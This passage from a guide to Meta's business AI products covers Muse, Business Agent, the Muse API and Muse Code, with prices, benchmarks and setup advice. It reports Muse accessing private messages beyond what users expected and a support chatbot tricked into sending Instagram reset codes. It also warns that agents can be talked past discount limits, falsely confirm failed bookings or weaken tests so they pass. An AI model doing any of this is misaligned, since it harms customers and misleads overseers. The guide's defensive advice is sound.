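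Muse reminded another employee to answer a sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that the employee had not connected. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to see whether this would happen again. Muse read Signal messages on request on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, using permissions from its initial setup instead of a connector. Roberts maintained that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Both accounts can be true, because a user may agree to a broad permission during setup without realising that it covers private messages.

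In September, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) relayed a similar complaint that Muse copied Apple messages to its cloud even after a user had told it not to. Paul attributes an accusation of this kind to a columnist at Inc. magazine, and reports that Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over what agents do with their data. A firm that wants to know what Muse can read therefore has to check both the list of connectors and the permissions on each phone and computer where an employee has installed the app.

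In October, conversations leaked through Muse's chat-sharing feature. Researchers gained access to 6,800 shared chats, some with internal company documents, and Meta suspended the feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). The virtual machine doesn't protect shared chats, because they are available outside it.

These reports don't show how common such failures are. Paul puts Muse's downloads at more than 10 million, and two dozen posts from one company's staff aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. Employees may notice and report more problems than ordinary users do, and they used the product from the beginning, when it was least mature. Much of the risk falls on the customer. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does.

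### Which protections cover business customers

Sheasha's post describes the consumer agent on 8 September, three weeks before Muse for Small Business appeared. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that Muse was then a product for adults in the United States who wanted help with schedules, shopping and long-term goals. Muse for Small Business is the same agent with more connectors, so it very likely runs in the same kind of virtual machine, with the same cell, credential store, classifiers and Sentinel. This is an inference, because Meta does not appear to have published a separate security description for the business version.

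Meta explicitly extends to small firms the requirement that the owner approve anything Muse publishes, sends or spends. This requirement has to cover more in a business, where Muse may have access to Stripe and QuickBooks as well as a mailbox.

In September, shortly before Meta announced the enterprise platform, Columbus looked for the central controls that larger companies need and found no administrator console and no way to export Muse's activity log to a company's security monitoring. Muse also had no link to data-loss prevention software, which companies use to stop confidential files from leaving.

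The lack of such controls matters even in companies that never chose to use Muse, because an employee can install it and connect a work account. Columbus gave Muse seven plain-language requests and got a working application for tracking business deals. In another test, Muse wrote a row into a live Google spreadsheet in nine seconds. That test used a personal account, so it didn't show whether a company's controls would have detected the change. Columbus advises security teams to check the connected services' records, including which API keys they have issued, because tools that track only sign-in permissions won't show a key an employee has given Muse.

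The Muse Secure VM and Sentinel are documented only for Muse. Muse Code has its own sandbox, and a company that builds an agent on the Muse API has to provide its own isolation, credential store and approval step. Desai promised security "from the outset" for all the enterprise products, but Meta has not said, for example, that a shopper's message to Business Agent passes through anything like Sentinel.

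## Meta Business Agent: serving and selling to customers

Meta Business Agent's mistakes go straight to customers, so a lot depends on the information and instructions the firm gives it beforehand.

### Setting up the agent

A small firm can switch the agent on in an app it already uses. Wati, a vendor of WhatsApp software, describes a version in the WhatsApp Business app that learns from the firm's past chats, business profile and product catalogue. The Messenger version learns from the firm's Facebook Page, past conversations and website. Setup takes little work, but the agent may learn outdated policies from old chats. If the clothes shop offered free returns last year and has since stopped, someone should check what the agent tells customers about returns.

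Larger firms use the Business Agent Platform and supply the agent's material themselves. Meta (2026) explains in *Meta Business Agent Platform overview* that the firm provides business information, web pages, files and answers to common questions. The firm also writes skills, which set the agent's tone and priorities, and can connect its systems so the agent can look up an order or book an appointment.

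The business information has six fixed fields for facts such as opening hours, policies and contact details, according to *Configure your agent* by 360dialog, a company that provides businesses with access to WhatsApp's API. Everything else goes into the common questions or the files. 360dialog's *Known limitations*, last reviewed on 10 November 2026, lists faults the company found while testing the agent, including that it fails to read CSV spreadsheets and tables inside PDF files. A clothes shop's size chart is probably such a table, so the shop would have to rewrite it as questions and answers.

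Meta automatically reviews every skill. If a skill fails the review, the platform saves it but never applies it. The firm's software still receives a message that the skill was created, so a shop could believe its new refund rule was in force when it wasn't. The firm can catch this by checking each skill's status, then testing the agent with an allowlist of up to 20 contacts before opening it to everyone.

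Meta excludes finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services from the platform. Firms in other sectors must be in an authorised country and pass Meta's verification.

### One conversation on WhatsApp

Meta's pricing documentation contains a sample conversation that suits the clothes shop. A shopper leaves a jacket in the online basket, and the shop sends a reminder on WhatsApp. The shopper asks whether the jacket comes in a small. This question opens a 24-hour window in which the shop may reply freely, and each further message from the shopper restarts the window.

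The agent is the first to respond on the shop's number. It can read text, images and transcripts of voice notes, but not videos or documents that customers send. To answer the question about size, it needs the catalogue and, ideally, a connection to the stock system, because the catalogue may show that the jacket comes in a small but not whether one is left. With that connection, the agent requests the number in stock for that jacket and size, then writes a reply.

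The shopper then asks for the jacket in white. If the shop doesn't have one, the agent can recommend something similar from the catalogue. It could also book a fitting if the shop has connected its appointment calendar. The agent should confirm the time only after the calendar has accepted the booking, because a language model can write "you're booked for Thursday" even if the request failed.

In Meta's example, a shopper is ready to pay, but their card has expired. The agent hands the conversation to a member of staff, who resolves the problem, and the shop sends an order confirmation. With a valid card and a connected order system, the agent might have completed the sale itself.

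The transfer to a person is one of the weaker parts of the product. The agent stops answering a chat once it hands it over, so a customer who writes at midnight gets no reply until staff come to work. The transfer notice is fixed text that doesn't adapt to the customer's language. When staff hand the conversation back, the agent loses the earlier context. If the customer then asks to add gift wrapping, the agent may not be able to identify the order.

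### Compared with rule-based bots

An older bot returns a prepared answer for each menu option or keyword its developer has listed. A bot with a rule for "size" might send this shopper the size chart, although they wanted to know about stock. A message such as "got this in S?" might match no rule. Business Agent can handle both wordings and connect the later question about white to the jacket.

A script is still the better choice for a refund policy or a safety warning, because it gives the same answer every time and the shop can read all its possible answers in advance. A language model can misread a policy or invent an exception to it. 360dialog also found that Business Agent doesn't always reply in the customer's language, a problem that a scripted bot with a language menu would avoid.

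### The Business Agent Platform

Meta (2026) announced the platform on 3 June in *Be There for Every Customer With Meta Business Agent*, along with the agent's worldwide expansion. The announcement lists Shopify, Zendesk and the online marketplace Shopee among the systems that firms can connect. Meta also promises larger firms "enterprise-grade controls, guardrails, and measurement". Reuters reported after an interview with Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, that Meta planned to send engineers to work inside large customers' organisations and write custom code for them.

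The controls include the allowlist, the skills, a cap on token use and the choice of when to transfer a conversation. CIO's *Meta wants to turn a billion customer chats into enterprise AI agents* (2026) adds that administrators can set thresholds beyond which the agent needs a person to step in. For measurement, the platform offers records of conversations, individual turns and the agent's calls to other systems. A firm can use the call records to check whether the agent made the bookings it confirmed.

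A skill is a weak way to enforce a limit because it is only an instruction to a language model. Suppose the clothes shop's skill limits discounts to 10%. A persistent customer may still talk the agent into 30%. If the shop's order system rejects any discount above 10%, the agent can still promise 30%, but it can't place the order at that price.

Connecting the agent to other systems also takes more work than the list of well-known names suggests. In November, 360dialog's customers still had to connect each system through its API and define the actions the agent could take. Meta had not yet added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. 360dialog described the whole product as in early access.

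| Feature | State, from Meta's June announcement and 360dialog's November review |
|---|---|
| Answers, recommendations, bookings and transfer to staff | Available on WhatsApp |
| Agent on Instagram | Open to businesses since June |
| Links to a firm's own systems | Available through each system's API |
| Connectors that use MCP | Planned |
| Morning briefing on overnight chats | Selected businesses in June, with a waiting list |
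| Market research, calendar tools and competitive intelligence | Promised in June without a date |
| Finding a firm and its agent through WhatsApp search | Promised "soon" in June |

The morning briefing, market research and calendar tools would make Business Agent more of a general assistant for the owner, overlapping with Muse. For now, the best reason for a firm to choose it is that it can answer customers.

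### What a reply costs

Meta has charged platform customers $2 per million tokens worldwide since the free introductory period ended on 1 August. The price includes message delivery. Meta (2026) estimates in *Upcoming pricing updates for Meta Business Agent, service and utility messages* that a typical reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, which comes to 4 to 5 cents. Wati describes the version in the WhatsApp Business app as free, and Meta does not appear to have published a price for the paid subscriptions it promised in June.

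Twenty thousand tokens is about 15,000 English words, far more than any reply contains. Most of that is presumably text the model reads before answering, such as the shop's instructions, its knowledge and the conversation so far. Even a question about opening hours costs 16 to 20 cents in Meta's example, because answering it takes four messages. Helping a customer assemble a product takes ten messages and costs 40 to 50 cents.

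If the clothes shop has 400 conversations a month with five replies each, it pays for 2,000 replies, or $80 to $100, which is cheap compared with an employee's time. A prankster who draws 500 replies out of the agent costs the shop $20 to $25, so a cap is worth setting. The cap needs to be higher than the usage the shop expects to be billed for, because it counts all the tokens the agent consumes, while Meta may bill for fewer. A firm that pays by credit line also has to watch its credit limit, because Meta suspends the agent when the firm reaches it.

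Replies from staff or another company's AI are a separate category called service messages. Meta began charging for these on 1 October, after the first 1,000 per phone number each month, according to charles' *Understand Meta's WhatsApp Pricing (Revised October 1, 2026)* (2026). Meta's own estimates for 1,000 AI replies in Brazil are $40 to $50 with Business Agent, about $27 with a simpler AI from another supplier and $97 with a more complex one. The last two figures include $6.80 for delivery.

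These are Meta's estimates of its competitors' prices, and they don't subtract the free messages. A shop that sends only 1,000 service messages a month would pay nothing to deliver them, so the simpler alternative would cost about $20. Business Agent looks like good value for complicated questions, but a shop that mostly answers questions about opening hours and delivery times could pay half as much elsewhere.

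### How many firms use it, and with what results

In June, Meta said that more than one million businesses were using a Business Agent on WhatsApp and Messenger. Reuters reported that this number covered earlier chatbot versions. A Portuguese-language report from July by Meta (2026) also gives a figure of more than one million, but for weekly use. The weekly figure is better evidence of regular use, but it doesn't show how many of those businesses had moved to the new version or how many customers got a useful answer.

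Meta also cites more than one billion active conversations with businesses every day. This figure covers all business conversations on its three messaging apps, and most of those conversations may involve no AI. CIO's report combines the two figures, which makes it seem that a million firms are using the agent in a billion conversations.

Meta does not appear to have published results from a named Business Agent customer with a baseline. A useful comparison would give, for example, the share of a retailer's chats that ended in a sale in similar weeks before and after it switched on the agent. A firm can run its own test by leaving the agent off for a random group of customers and comparing sales, complaints and staff hours with those for the rest. It should count a chat as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back with the same problem, because people also stop writing when they give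 up.

Carmi Levy, a technology analyst quoted by CIO, thinks the agent will be easiest to sell to small and medium-sized firms that have spent years on Meta's apps. Levy expects an "uphill battle" to win large customers, whose workflows are more complex and who already trust other suppliers.

### A security failure in Meta's own support chatbot

Shortly before the June launch, hackers got Meta's customer-support chatbot to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. According to CIO, which cites the security firm Malwarebytes, the attackers made their connection appear to come from the account holder's location and started an ordinary password reset. The chatbot then emailed a one-time code. It was authorized to help with account access but didn't verify that it was dealing with the account's owner. Meta has since fixed the problem.

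Gleit said "It wasn't the agent" and blamed a faulty technical check in a separate system that people discovered by using the agent. Security researchers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its own authority for someone who has none. Either way, the missing protection was an identity check that didn't depend on the chatbot's judgement.

The support chatbot is separate from Business Agent, but a shop can make the same mistake. If its agent can look up any order by number, a stranger who guesses numbers may learn customers' names and addresses. The order system should share an order's details only when the phone number on the chat matches the one on the order, or after the customer proves their identity some other way.

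### The dispute over other companies' assistants

Meta's rules for WhatsApp also affect companies that compete with its AI. Since 15 January 2026, Meta has barred AI providers from offering general-purpose assistants through WhatsApp's business platform, except where the law requires it to allow them. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists exceptions for Italy from 16 February, Brazil and the rest of the European Economic Area from 11 March, and Türkiye from 15 October.

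Meta has had to allow these assistants in Italy, the rest of the European Economic Area, Brazil and Türkiye. It charged their providers for each message in Italy and the rest of the EEA until 13 May, and still does in Brazil. It has not charged providers in Türkiye.

The clothes shop can still use another supplier's AI to answer its customers, because the restriction covers only general-purpose assistants. But it would be relying on Meta, which sells a competing agent, sets the price of delivering messages and can rewrite the terms. A shop that wants to be able to switch suppliers should store its answers and product information outside Meta's platform.

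### Selling to shoppers who use Muse

A shopper can also send Muse to buy the jacket. Zuckerberg said on the October earnings call that shopping is Muse's most common use and that the average purchase is over $200. According to 东方财富网's translation, that average includes travel, and more than a quarter of Muse's users do something related to shopping. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only* reports that an inspection of the app's code found three separate checkout paths, so these orders may not all reach shops in the same way.

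Meta plans to charge the merchant a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives no rate or starting date. Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to bring in more per user than Meta's existing apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, Meta would earn $10 on a $200 order and would need 30 such orders a year to earn $300 from one user. Meta would therefore need frequent purchases, a higher rate or substantial other income from Muse.

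The effect on a shop depends on how many of these sales are new. Let S be the sales that come through Muse, m the shop's margin before the fee, r the commission rate and q the share of sales that the shop would not have made otherwise. The shop gains

S × (q × m − r).

If the shop's margin is 40% and half the sales are new, it breaks even at a commission of 20%. If only one sale in ten is new, it breaks even at 4%, because it is mostly paying Meta for customers it already had.

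### The Personal Agent Protocol

At present, Muse often has to use a shop's website as a person would, but Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects agents to move away from this. On 6 October, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, an open standard for how personal agents interact with businesses. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Shopify, Stripe, Walmart, Genesys, Instinct and Rocket as the other companies developing it.

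The official Personal Agent Protocol website uses the return of a jacket as an example. Applied to Muse and the clothes shop, it would work like this:

1. Muse looks for a small file, poppy.json, at a fixed place on the shop's website. The file identifies the shop and lists its sign-in service, its APIs and its own agent, if it has one.
2. Muse checks that the sign-in service names the shop's domain as one it serves. This makes it harder for a fraudster to substitute a false sign-in page.
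3. Muse asks the shop's agent about returns. General questions need no sign-in.
4. When the shop's agent needs to see the order, the shopper signs in on the shop's own page and chooses whether Muse may view the account, make changes or both.
5. Muse arranges the return, and its access lasts until the shopper or the shop withdraws it.

The shop decides what agents can do. It might let any agent search the catalogue, show past orders only after sign-in and require the shopper's approval for a purchase. Without such a standard, the shop can either block an agent or let it sign in with the shopper's password and do everything the shopper can. Business Agent would be an obvious choice to respond on the shop's behalf, but Meta does not appear to have said whether it will support the protocol.

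Version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol came out in November. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, relays Sierra's statement that every Shopify shop now publishes the file automatically and that Muse looks for it first on every site it visits. But the files of three Shopify shops, checked on 17 November, still used version 0.4, which an agent that supports only 1.0 can't use. Payments tied to a shopper's approval were still on the roadmap, so Muse needs another way to pay.

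Li admitted that adoption "will likely be uneven", since many businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes how large retailers are setting their own terms for shopping agents. In a presentation, Handa (2026) also lists Meta among the supporters of a separate standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, along with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A small shop would do better to let its shop software handle both standards than to build its own support for either.

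Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, welcomes the open standard but expects companies to make money by controlling which shops agents find, what permissions they have by default and who handles the payment. An agent that compares dozens of shops in seconds also weakens brand loyalty and leaves less room to sell extras. Neely adds that the protocol doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. If Muse orders the wrong size and the shop has to cover the return, the shop could lose the postage as well as the sale. It should find out whether Meta would refund the commission.

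## The Muse API: models, access and price

A firm that finds Business Agent too limited can build its own support software on the Muse API, which Meta's documentation calls the Model API.

### What a program sends and what it gets back

Suppose the clothes shop wants to automate its first replies to support emails, and a customer asks where order 5512 is. The shop's software sends Meta's servers a request that includes a secret key identifying the shop's account. The request also specifies a model and contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message and settings such as how much the model should reason before answering. The response contains the generated text and a count of the tokens used.

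The model has no way of knowing where the order is, so the request also describes tools. These are functions in the shop's own software that the model can ask to use:

1. The software sends the customer's message and the description of a tool, find_order, which needs an order number.
2. The model returns a request to run find_order with the number 5512.
3. The software checks that the customer's email address matches the order, then looks it up.
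4. The software sends the result to the model with the conversation so far.
5. The model writes a reply, which the software sends or puts in a queue for staff.

The model never connects directly to the order system, so the shop's software can enforce the shop's rules in step 3. The model can request several tools at once, for example to look up the order and check the courier's tracking page.

Meta also offers structured output, which makes the model answer in a format the developer defines. The shop could ask for a category, an urgency level and a draft reply in three labelled fields, which its software could use to sort the tickets. Structured output guarantees the format of the answer but not its accuracy, so a refund complaint could still be labelled "delivery". With search grounding, the model searches the web and cites what it finds.

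The shop has to keep its key secret. Meta's *Authentication* warns that someone with a leaked key can use up the shop's request limits, open its uploaded files and send requests in its name. The key therefore belongs on the shop's server, not in the code of its web pages, which any visitor can read.

### Switching from OpenAI or Anthropic

The Muse API accepts requests in three formats at the same price per token. Responses and Chat Completions follow OpenAI's formats, and Messages follows Anthropic's. Developers who use OpenAI's software library can switch to Muse by changing the server address, the key and the model's name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also run on a Muse model.

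OpenAI's library doesn't load Meta's key automatically. If a developer changes only the address, the library may send the firm's OpenAI key to Meta, and the request will fail.

The old model's behaviour doesn't carry over to Muse Spark. An instruction that got two-sentence replies from a GPT model may get five sentences from Muse Spark, so the shop should run a few hundred old tickets through both models before it switches. Uploaded files, custom-trained models, negotiated limits and data agreements stay with the old provider.

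Performance on tasks with several steps can also get worse without producing an error. In the Responses format, the software can receive the model's reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request. Without that setting, according to Meta's documentation, the model restarts its reasoning at each turn and can lose track of what it was doing. Only Responses has all the features, so a developer who keeps an older Chat Completions program saves work at first but may have to rewrite part of it later.

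### Models, limits and regions

The API opened with Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta announced on 9 July in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. Version 1.2 followed in the summer and 1.3 in September. Meta added Muse Wonder on 12 October and Muse Ember, the smallest and cheapest model, on 9 November. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also introduced Muse Wonder Full, but only for Muse Code subscribers.

| Model | Context window, in tokens | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
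|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember 1.0 | 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Contributor | About 1 million | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Standard | About 1 million | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,048,576 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

The Spark prices come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, and the Muse Wonder prices come from *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai. On the Contributor tier, Meta may train future models on the customer's prompts and outputs. Cached input is text that Meta has recently processed for the same customer, such as long instructions at the start of every request.

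A model's context window is the amount of material it can take into account at once. A million tokens is close to 800,000 English words, far more than any support ticket needs. All of Muse Ember's rates triple when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026).

Muse Spark and Muse Wonder accept text, images, video, audio and PDF files. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), an entry in a British software directory, lists text and images as inputs for Muse Ember and says Meta also claims support for audio and video. All three models return only text. Meta has separate models for generating images and transcribing speech.

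LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a notice from a company whose software connects programs to many different models, gives the limits for Muse Spark 1.3 as 3,000 requests a minute on the Standard tier and 100 on the Contributor tier. All of a team's keys share one limit, so creating more keys doesn't raise it. At one request per ticket, 10,000 tickets would take at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds on Standard or 100 minutes on Contributor. Neither limit matters much for tickets that arrive over a month, but the Contributor limit could delay a shop that wants to reclassify its whole archive or has a Black Friday rush.

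Meta's overview and model list don't list the countries where the API is available or the regions where Meta processes requests. A European firm that must keep data in the EU needs Meta to confirm the processing region in writing before it starts using the API. TrustList reports that customers can also reach Muse Ember, Muse Spark and Muse Wonder through Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, which may be easier for a firm that already has a contract with either company.

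### Models a firm can run itself

Meta also releases some models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. A firm can run such a model on its own computers without sending Meta any prompts, but it has to maintain and secure those computers itself.

Muse Glimmer, released in August, is small enough for this to be practical. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta derived it from a larger Muse model and designed it for local use. It has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. The parameters take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces that to about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped desktop computer.

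The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* puts this at 52 kibibytes per token, compared with 840 for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B. At those rates, a 100,000-token file would need about 5 gigabytes with Muse Glimmer and 80 with Gemma.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October with a context window of about a million tokens. The next day, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five outside companies that would run it for customers, all at $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output. Meta charges the same for Muse Spark 1.3, so a firm can choose its supplier but won't pay less. Two of the five used a version compressed to 4 bits, which can make answers slightly worse.

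Running a small model independently may not save money either. The cheapest host for Muse Glimmer in early December charged $0.25 for input and $1.10 for output, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Muse Ember costs less than half as much on Meta's API, and its context window is much longer than Glimmer's 131,000 tokens. The better reason to choose Glimmer is to keep confidential documents inside the firm.

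### The cost of 10,000 support tickets

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 tickets a month, each with 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. If N is the number of tickets, i and o are the input and output tokens per ticket, and p and q are the prices per million tokens, the monthly bill is

N × (i × p + o × q) / 1,000,000.

The shop uses 30 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens. On Muse Spark's Standard tier in late September, the input cost $37.50 and the output $17.00, a total of $54.50. TrustList showed the same prices in November, so the total hasn't changed.

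Lushbinary, a software consultancy, listed a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at $5 for input and $30 for output in May. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives the same $30 output price for GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July.

| Model | Input | Output | Total | Total with 1,000 reasoning tokens per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, Contributor | $3.00 | $0.80 | $3.80 | $5.80 |
| Muse Ember 1.0 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
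| **Muse Spark 1.3, Standard** | **$37.50** | **$17.00** | **$54.50** | **$97.00** |
| Muse Wonder | $120.00 | $80.00 | $200.00 | $400.00 |
| GPT-5.5, May price | $150.00 | $120.00 | $270.00 | $570.00 |

The last column matters because these models write out reasoning that the customer never sees. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* explains that Meta bills this reasoning as output. The 1,000-token figure is invented, and the real number depends on the model, the reasoning setting and the difficulty of the ticket. The shop can find the real number in the usage count in each response.

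If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens are the same instructions every time and Meta always finds them in its cache, caching reduces the input cost on Muse Spark's Standard tier from $37.50 to $15.50. LiteLLM lists a fee of $2.50 per 1,000 web searches, so one search per ticket would add $25.

The comparison depends heavily on which rival is chosen. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output in May, according to Lushbinary. At those prices, the same tickets would cost $77.50. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same text may be 3,000 tokens on one and 3,300 on another.

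Business Agent would cost $400 to $500 for 10,000 replies, at 4 to 5 cents each, including delivery. With the API, the shop has to build, host and maintain its own software, and paying a programmer for a few days would use up a year's savings from using the API.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) reports that the average cost per task in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, rose 37%, from $0.29 with Muse Spark 1.1 to $0.40 with version 1.2. Meta had kept the price per token the same. Meta says that version 1.3 uses 25% fewer tokens than 1.2, which would roughly cancel the increase if costs fell in proportion.

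At this scale, accuracy is worth more than cheap tokens. If a better model avoids one wrong answer in every hundred tickets, and each wrong answer takes an employee ten minutes to correct, it saves almost 17 hours a month. At $20 an hour, that is $333, more than the $215.50 cost difference between Muse Spark and GPT-5.5. The Contributor tier saves only $50.70, which is a small discount in exchange for customers' emails.

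### Test results

The most recent independent figures are for Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one Intelligence Index and records the average cost of a task at list prices. Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026), published on 8 December with an improved version of the model, compares these results with those of small models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each at its highest reasoning setting:

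| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember 1.1 | 40.8 | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.5 | $0.411 |
| Muse Ember 1.0 | 36.1 | $0.136 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.9 | $0.152 |

Meta chose the rivals, but TrustList found nearly the same result for Muse Ember 1.0 on Artificial Analysis's site in November, with a score of 36 and a cost of $0.14. The new version leads on AutomationBench-AA, a test of complete business workflows, with 42.2 against 20.2 for GPT-6 Luna and 13.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku is still ahead on FrontierCode, which judges whether code is good enough to merge into a real project.

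Scores from different months are hard to compare. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) gave Muse Ember 1.0 a score of 46 on Artificial Analysis's coding index. The December announcement gives it 40 and version 1.1 a score of 46. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also scored lower in December, so the test or its set-up probably changed. Comparing version 1.0's November score with version 1.1's December score would suggest no improvement in coding, although the December scores show a six-point gain.

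Muse Spark's Standard tier may also be poor value compared with Muse Ember. By Meta's figures, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 on the Intelligence Index, about the same as Muse Ember 1.0, but costs more than ten times as much for the shop's tickets. The shop should try Muse Ember first and move up only if Muse Ember gets too many tickets wrong. It should also check whether Meta may train on the data the shop sends to Muse Ember.

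For Muse Spark 1.3 against larger rivals, Meta published its own comparison in September, with every model at maximum reasoning:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench: business workflows | 49.6 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| JobBench: professional use of tools | 64.9 | 45.4 | 65.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0: operating a computer, complete tasks only | 32.0 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
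| DeepSearchQA: research on the web | 90.3 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
| MRCR: details in 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 98.1 | 73.8 | Not given |
| DeepSWE 1.1: long programming tasks | 75.4 | 73.0 | 74.0 |

Muse Spark is close to Claude Opus 5 on most of these tests and well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on very long texts. Its predecessor, version 1.2, scored only 55.5 on the long-text test, so a firm that gave up on using it for long contracts has reason to try the new version. None of the three models scores much above 50 on AutomationBench, which is a good reason to keep a person involved in any workflow that moves money.

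Meta's own tests may somewhat overstate its models' performance. Muse Glimmer beat Qwen3.6, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, on most of Meta's benchmarks, but Raschka notes that it scored slightly below Qwen3.6 on the Intelligence Index. A difference of one or two points in Meta's September comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

The results for Muse Wonder are more uneven. Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an AI-written French summary, reports Meta's October comparison of five models. Muse Wonder had the best score on MemoryBench, 85.6, but scored 50.0 on ProgramBench, against 70.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder Full, which API customers can't use, had Meta's best programming result, scoring 79.0 on DeepSWE 1.1 against 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

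## Muse Code: the coding agent

Unlike the Muse API, Muse Code is a ready-made coding agent, with tools for reading a software project, changing its files and running commands. A programmer starts it in a terminal, a window for typing commands. It can also run in continuous integration (CI), the automatic checks that run whenever someone changes a project's code.

*Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* (Campbell, 2026) reported the agent's release on 5 August. In September, Meta announced on its developer site that Muse Code was out of beta, although the same page still labelled it a "public preview". Muse Code runs on macOS and Linux. On Windows it needs WSL, Microsoft's Linux environment, according to Composio's *Muse Code vs Claude Code*. 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Code AI coding agent for macOS and Linux* noted that it had no desktop app at launch, unlike Anthropic's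 Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### One bug, from report to review

Suppose the clothes shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a customer complains about paying for delivery on an order of exactly $50. The programmer starts Muse Code in the website's project folder and confirms that the folder is trustworthy. Muse Code then loads any instructions, skills and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) stored with the project.

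The programmer types /plan and pastes in the complaint. Muse Code searches the project and finds that the website gives free delivery only on orders over $50, when it should also include orders of exactly $50. It proposes adding a test for a $50 order, correcting the condition and running all the tests, then waits for approval. Verdict describes two related commands: /grill looks for weaknesses in a plan, and /goal keeps the agent working towards a set objective. Here, /grill might raise the issue of whether a $55 order still qualifies after a 10% discount brings it to $49.50, which only the shop can decide.

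Once the programmer approves the plan, Muse Code writes the new test and runs it. The test should fail at first, which confirms that it reproduces the bug. Muse Code then corrects the condition and runs all the tests. If another one fails, it reads the error message and tries again.

Background agents can meanwhile look for the same mistake elsewhere in the project. They stay active for the whole session so they don't have to gather the same information twice, according to Meta's launch text on IT-Online. Agentpedia's *Meta Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) notes that such agents can also hold on to a conclusion that later edits have made false.

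Finally, the programmer reads the changed lines and sends them to a colleague for review, while CI reruns the tests on a clean copy of the project. The reviewer should check that Muse Code fixed the website rather than just weakening the test, since either would make the test pass.

Muse Code records every model call, command, approval and edit in a log on the programmer's computer, and can resume from it after a crash. If the crash interrupted an edit, the log can't show whether the edit went through, so the agent has instructions to check the file before retrying the edit. Kira (2026), in *Meta Muse Code review*, warns that pressing Escape interrupts only the current turn. The programmer has to type /stop to halt background agents and commands.

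### Approvals and the sandbox

Muse Code has two protections, both on by default. Approvals make it stop before certain actions, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system limits what its commands can do. The table shows the August defaults, as Kira and Agentpedia describe them from Meta's beta documentation. Meta may have changed some since.

| Action | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Change a file in the project | The sandbox allows it |
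| Change the project's version history or Muse Code's own settings and memory | The sandbox blocks it |
| Change a file elsewhere on the computer | The sandbox blocks it, except in a temporary folder |
| Read a file elsewhere on the computer | The sandbox allows it |
| Connect to a new network address | Muse Code stops for approval |
| Use a tool connected through MCP | **The tool runs outside the sandbox** |
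| Run a hook | **The hook runs outside both the sandbox and the approval system** |

A single command can have several stages, such as building the website and then deleting old files. Muse Code checks each stage, and if the programmer rejects the deletion, the build doesn't run either. It also won't run any command unless it can confirm that the sandbox is working.

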